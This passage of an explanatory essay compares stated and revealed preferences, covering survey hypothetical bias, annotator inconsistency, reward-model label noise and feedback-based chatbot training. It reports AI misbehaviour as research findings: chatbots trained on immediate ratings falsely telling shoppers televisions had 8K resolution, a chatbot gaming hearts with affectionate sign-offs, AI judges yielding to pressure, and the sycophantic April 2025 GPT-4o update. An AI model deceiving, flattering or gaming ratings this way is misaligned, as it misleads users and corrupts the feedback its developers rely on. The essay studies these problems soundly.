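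The newer studies vary widely. In one on flu vaccination, the predictions were right for 391 of 418 people, whereas predicting yes for everyone would have been right for 263. In one on bowel cancer screening, the predictions were right for 513 of 568 people, but predicting yes for everyone would have been right for the 520 who were screened. Without three studies that share an author, the pooled specificity falls to 39%. Predictions of refusals were more accurate in studies done in clinics than in studies done elsewhere, perhaps because the decision felt more real to people there.

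Quaife and colleagues note that two of their six studies had records for only about a quarter of the respondents. If people who used the service were easier to trace, this dropout would also make the surveys seem more accurate than they were.

Predicted overall shares can be far off here too. Zhang and colleagues describe a Dutch survey that predicted 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality, but only 21.7% did. Many went to a nearby hospital. The Swiss study tested whether the trade-offs between attributes were right, but none of the 14 studies did.

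### Would an annotator choose the same answer again?

Annotators rarely act on the answers they choose, so researchers can't check those choices against later behavior, but they can ask the annotators again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

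If a person picks her favorite of two answers with probability p each time, her two choices agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 80%, so even a perfect model of these people would have predicted only about 80% of their choices. The estimate is rough because the sample is tiny and some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversing their answer.

Other people's judgments match a user's vote to some extent. *Search Arena* (2025) collected users' votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. On 100 of these comparisons, three experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Both results concern single choices, but they compare one judgment with another rather than with the person's behavior.

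### The swapped answers

People often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for the option they rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, made the same kind of swap with people comparing chatbot answers.

Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

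One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The reasons people gave suggest that they were less blind than the 91% implies:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
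|---|---|
| The participant reported the swap | 9% |
| Content of the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the answer on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, people explained their real choice without mentioning that the page showed a different answer. Language models did the first sorting of these explanations, so the exact shares are uncertain. The page also showed only one answer and no label, which made the swap hard to spot.

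Wu concludes that annotators' preferences are not the stable internal states that reward modeling assumes. The experiment is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, which matters to developers who collect written reasons along with choices, but it is weaker evidence about the choices themselves. Someone can have a good reason to prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget a moment later which one they preferred. Asking people to choose again, as in the three-day test, measures stability more directly.

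### AI judges under pressure

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. Each model first chose an answer and explained why. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

A model can detect a swapped choice by rereading its own explanation, so in another condition the models gave their choice without explaining it. Four of the 15 then accepted the wrong choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still detected nearly every swap.

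Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Developers who use an AI judge normally ask for a single verdict, so this weakness should do little damage to training data. It would matter in a system where several models debate before they decide. Most of the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are also well behind current ones.

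### What swapped labels do to a reward model

To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu trained two small reward models on the HH data after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% of them reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of the labels wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

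The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. Reversing a random fifth of the labels lowers a 73% majority to 64% and reduces the score gap from 1.0 to 0.57. The better answer still has the higher score, so accuracy hardly changes. Random swaps, like hurried annotators, therefore reduce the scale of the scores, and a developer who checks only accuracy would miss this.

With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from its clean version. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The model's own scores still rose with the number of answers available, which would have looked like progress. The model had also learned to favor longer answers.

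Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because people are least consistent when they have only a slight preference. But Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, and completely undecided annotators would get only about half of them wrong.

### Annotators' scores and ordinary use

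Two recent studies from Meta compare reward models with what users of its assistant do. In the first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. They averaged its scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the assistant. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried the versions.

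They then trained chatbots on a combination of this score and two others, for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' comparisons. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, but it scored lower on both of the annotator-based measures.

The users could still be wrong. They give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase is roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts are common in emotional conversations and often come at the end. One chatbot learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!" People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, but this may only mean that people who already like the assistant give more hearts and keep using it.

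Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They used it to forecast which changes to the assistant would raise or lower engagement over a week, and checked the forecasts against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Forecasts based on the raw scores got the direction wrong 31 times. After the researchers calibrated the scores on earlier experiments, there were no such errors. The F1 score, which combines the share of forecasts that were right with the share of real changes that were forecast, rose from 34% to 81%.

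Both studies test overall shares, meaning how a whole population of users responds to a new version. They give little evidence about whether a model can predict one user's choice. Li and colleagues did not use annotators' votes, but their result suggests that a developer using such votes could compare a reward model's scores with past live experiments and correct the scores before relying on them. Engagement is still a doubtful target, since a user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

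Relative effects have received less attention. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimates how votes vary with formatting, length and language. It uses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government where people compare anonymous chatbots. It compares its rankings with other leaderboards, not with what users do later. A developer could come closer to the Swiss study by randomly varying one quality, such as length, both in the pairs that annotators see and in live answers. The developer could then check whether that quality has the same effect on annotators' choices as on whether users solve their problem.

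## Restaurant meals: do answers change when the choice is real?

The best of the Swiss surveys reproduced how voters had weighed applicants' attributes, even though its answers had no consequences. But voters don't pay for their choice either, whereas diners have to pay for their meals and eat them. In *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) tested whether people answer conjoint questions differently when they may have to buy what they choose.

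### Dinner specials in a Chinese restaurant

Researchers asked people about dinner specials in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some people answered hypothetical questions. For others, the researchers picked one of the person's choices at random, and she got that meal and paid for it. She did not know which question would count, so her best strategy was to answer each one as if she were ordering. Market researchers call this incentive-aligned conjoint. In the laptop bag test, by contrast, the conjoint questions were hypothetical and only the final choice was real.

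The researchers then used the part-worths from each version to predict real choices. For the top two choices, predictions were right 59% of the time using the version with real stakes and 26% using the hypothetical one. In a second experiment, with snacks, they were right 36% and 16% of the time. The gap between the two versions is more informative than the percentages, because a longer menu makes any prediction harder.

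People whose choices had real stakes were more sensitive to price, and their tastes varied in a different pattern. Extra weight on price can change which product people choose more often, whereas greater care alone would only raise the scale. In the earlier example, people chose the long-lasting headphones (part-worth 1.5) over the ones with a $50 discount (part-worth 1.0) 62% of the time. If real stakes doubled the part-worth of the discount, people would choose the discounted ones 62% of the time, and the extra hours would be worth $37.50 instead of $75.

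*Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* confirmed the benefit of real stakes with three more kinds of product. Its two experiments checked the predictions twice, once immediately and once two weeks later, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from people repeating what they had said minutes before.

### Real stakes with only one real product

A restaurant can cook any meal on its menu, but a firm that is still designing a product can't give people every version it asks about. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a way to give people's answers real consequences when only one version exists. The analyst uses a person's conjoint answers to estimate the most she would pay for that version, then draws a price at random. She buys the product at that price if it is no higher than her estimated limit, and otherwise buys nothing.

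Her answers affect whether she buys but not what she pays, so it is in her interest to answer truthfully. Suppose the product is worth $100 to her. If her answers imply $130 and the price comes out at $120, she has to pay $20 more than it is worth. If they imply $70 and the price comes out at $80, she misses a bargain. Ding tested this method with iPod packages and found that it predicted purchases much better than ordinary conjoint questions did.

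Respondents may find the procedure hard to follow. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010) compared it with a simpler procedure called RankOrder. The two predicted about equally well, but people found RankOrder easier to understand, and some would have paid to switch to it.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between hypothetical and real answers. They usually measure it as a ratio, dividing what people say they would pay by what they pay when the money is real. The average ratio depends on which studies go into it and how the analyst treats extreme results.

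*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found an average ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay of 1.21, after excluding two comparisons with ratios of about eight and nine. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) covered 28 studies, which also included public goods such as environmental protection. The median ratio was 1.35, but a few extreme values, one as high as 25, raised the mean to 2.60. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that another review, by Foster and Burrows, found a median of 1.39. People therefore typically overstate what they would pay by 20% to 40%, and the often repeated claim that they overstate it by a factor of two or three reflects a mean inflated by a few extreme values.

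The bias also varies with the product and the method. The table shows the overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts.

| Products and respondents | Direct question about price | Conjoint and similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods | 9% | 19% |
| Convenience goods, students only | −2% | 7% |
| Specialty goods, which take more effort to choose | 28% | 40% |

Many market researchers had expected conjoint analysis to do better than direct questions, because it resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that respondents may compare the prices shown without considering whether any is acceptable. Respondents may also make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it.

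Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based questions, which seems to contradict this, but the two papers classify questions differently. Murphy and colleagues count "Would you pay $20 for this?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. The results could both be true if simple yes-or-no questions produce less bias than conjoint questions.

People sometimes understate what they would pay. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid money to avoid eating unpleasant foods, and their real bids were higher than their hypothetical ones. If people merely spent imaginary money more freely, the hypothetical bids should have been higher here too. They apparently also underestimated how much they would mind the food until they were about to eat it.

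### Reminders and other cheap remedies

Real stakes are expensive and sometimes impossible, so researchers often use a short script called cheap talk. Before the questions begin, they tell respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay in surveys, and ask them to answer as if the money were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analyzed 67 studies and found that such scripts lower stated values by about 20%, enough to cancel an overstatement of 25%. A lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate, but the scripts worked better where the bias was larger, which is encouraging.

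The average covers many different scripts. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined 172 articles that printed the script they used. Only 10% of the scripts had all three parts of the original 1999 version, which described the bias, discussed its causes and explained why it matters. Another 10% had none of them. Twelve of the articles tested whether the script worked, and only three found it clearly effective.

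Other remedies include telling respondents that the results will influence a real decision, and asking them afterwards how sure they are, so that an analyst can count an unsure "yes" as a "no". Penn and Hu (2018) analyzed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and found that both methods reduced the bias. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 56 articles that tested remedies in choice experiments and found that the remedies were effective overall, with some variation. They recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. Most researchers pay the problem little attention, and fewer than 3% of publications on choice experiments mention hypothetical bias or external validity in the title, abstract or keywords.

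### One set of tastes, two scales

An analyst who also has market data can use it to correct the survey answers. The random part of utility may be larger in one source than in the other, so simply pooling them would be a mistake. The usual solution is to assume that both sources reflect the same tastes but to estimate a separate scale, μ, that multiplies every part-worth in the survey. The analyst sets the market's scale to 1 and finds the part-worths and μ that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the choices from both sources.

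Suppose headphones with noise cancellation are not yet on sale, so only the survey covers them (all numbers are invented):

| Attribute | Part-worth from market data | Part-worth from survey |
|---|---|---|
| 20 extra hours of battery life | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| $50 discount | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Noise cancellation | – | 0.60 |

The survey figures for battery life and price are half the market figures, so μ is 0.5. Noise cancellation is therefore worth 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.2 on the market's scale. At that value, 77% of buyers would choose headphones with noise cancellation over an otherwise equal pair without it. Using the survey figure directly would have given a prediction of 65%.

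The method assumes that μ is the same for every attribute, which the analyst can test on the attributes that appear in both sources. If shoppers, like the diners, cared more about price when they had to pay, the market figure for the discount might be 2.0. The survey's part-worth for battery life would still be half the market's, but its part-worth for the discount would be only a quarter. No single μ would fit both, so the analyst should estimate a separate price coefficient for each source and let the other attributes share coefficients across sources. The constants should usually come from the market too, since surveys can measure trade-offs accurately and still get the overall level wrong.

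The estimate of μ is also only as reliable as the rest of the model. In the study of alternative-fuel cars, the estimate more than tripled once the model allowed for different tastes.

### Advice rated before its consequences

Unlike an annotator, a user who rates a chatbot's advice bears the consequences of following it, which gives her a reason to be careful. But she often rates the advice before finding out whether it was any good.

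Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it doesn't. Before buying, she can only judge its expected value:

expected value = P(suitable) × 1 + P(unsuitable) × (−1)

If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is suitable, this is −0.6. A chatbot that persuades her the chance is 90% raises it to 0.8 without changing the television. If she rates the conversation at this point, training rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whether or not they are justified.

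In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots as shop assistants to see how much this matters. The chatbot had a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer didn't see the table, so she had to ask about the feature she needed before buying one product or nothing. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. If it had the feature, her utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the maximum was 1.

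A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. For one group of chatbots, it judged immediately after the customer's decision. For the other, it was first shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, a method called hindsight simulation. Training used 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

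The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
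|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because a developer with only the immediate ratings would conclude that the two chatbots were equally good.

The simulated outcomes do not have to be perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't gain by misleading the customer as long as the simulator is not given the chatbot's statements, because the simulator's mistakes are then unrelated to them. But in their experiments the truth was in a table. No such table exists for advice on whether to change jobs, and a simulator with the same errors as the chatbot would confirm its bad advice. The training also used a simulated judge and small models that are now old. The human test is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss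 serious harm, but it does not show that hindsight simulation would work for a general-purpose chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

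OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as one probable cause of a model update's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the causes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

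A small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 2 points lower on user ratings. If ratings get a weight of w and the main reward gets the rest, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

With w at 0.30, the honest answer leads by 0.10. If the chatbot gave both answers equally often before training and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, the tuned chatbot gives the honest answer 73% of the time. With w at 0.37, that falls to 25%. Several changes with small individual effects could each pass their own tests and still reverse the chatbot's behavior when combined.

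OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its trials with users rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI could not tell from the clicks that they had become a bad guide, just as the immediate ratings in the shopping experiment did not show which televisions were unsuitable.

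OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post, blamed the mistake on "too much" focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release for it even when user trials look good. Later ratings should help when users find out how the advice turned out, but less when they never learn that it was wrong or when flattery itself keeps them satisfied.

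### What annotation can borrow

Real stakes work best in annotation when the annotator can use the answer, for example by cooking from both recipes or running both programs before choosing. For most other questions, making her choice binding would achieve little, since an answer about someone else's mortgage doesn't affect her. Developers could instead recruit people who need the answer, or let an annotator's comparisons decide which of two chatbots she can use free for the next month. The chatbot option would be close to Ding's scheme with a single real product. It would give her a reason to choose carefully, although she could still miss a mistake that a chatbot states confidently.

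Reminders are easy to try. A script could warn annotators that people tend to reward flattery and confidence, and ask them to imagine acting on the answer. Survey evidence is only a weak guide here, because most of it concerns how much people say they would pay. To change which answer annotators choose, a reminder has to change how much weight they give to accuracy compared with charm. If it made them stricter about both answers by the same amount, their choice would stay the same.

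Asking annotators how sure they are helps less than it does in surveys. An unsure "yes" to a purchase can reasonably count as a "no", but an unsure vote for answer A can't be counted as a vote for B. Deleting the unsure votes would mostly remove close pairs, and the remaining data would make people seem more decided than they are.

Just as choice modelers calibrate on market data, a developer can calibrate a reward model by also collecting judgments made after the outcome. The reward model can use one score for both kinds of data, with μ set to 1 for the later judgments and estimated for the immediate ones. The many immediate comparisons help fit the score, and the later ones set its scale. But as with price, a single scale can't correct a difference in what people value. If people favor flattering answers in immediate comparisons but reject them in later ones, the model needs a separate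 flattery term for each source, and the developer should train the chatbot on the score that uses the later term.

Paying annotators for agreeing with one another gives them a real stake in their answers, but it rewards them for matching the majority rather than reporting their own preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, and each one earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Someone who prefers B has a 60% chance of the bonus if she says A and a 40% chance if she says B. Once everyone answers to maximize the bonus, A wins every comparison, and the fitted score gap grows without limit when it should be 0.41. An annotator who spots a false claim that her colleagues usually miss also earns more by ignoring it. Bonuses for correctly answering questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they don't cover matters of taste.

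Choice matching is more promising for those. *Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues, 2022) applied it to hypothetical surveys. It pays a person partly for how well she predicts others' answers, and partly for how well the people who gave the same answer as she did predict them. Someone with an unusual opinion can expect the people who share it to make the best predictions, so she has no reason to hide it. Developers would have to test whether annotators understand such a scheme well enough to respond to it.
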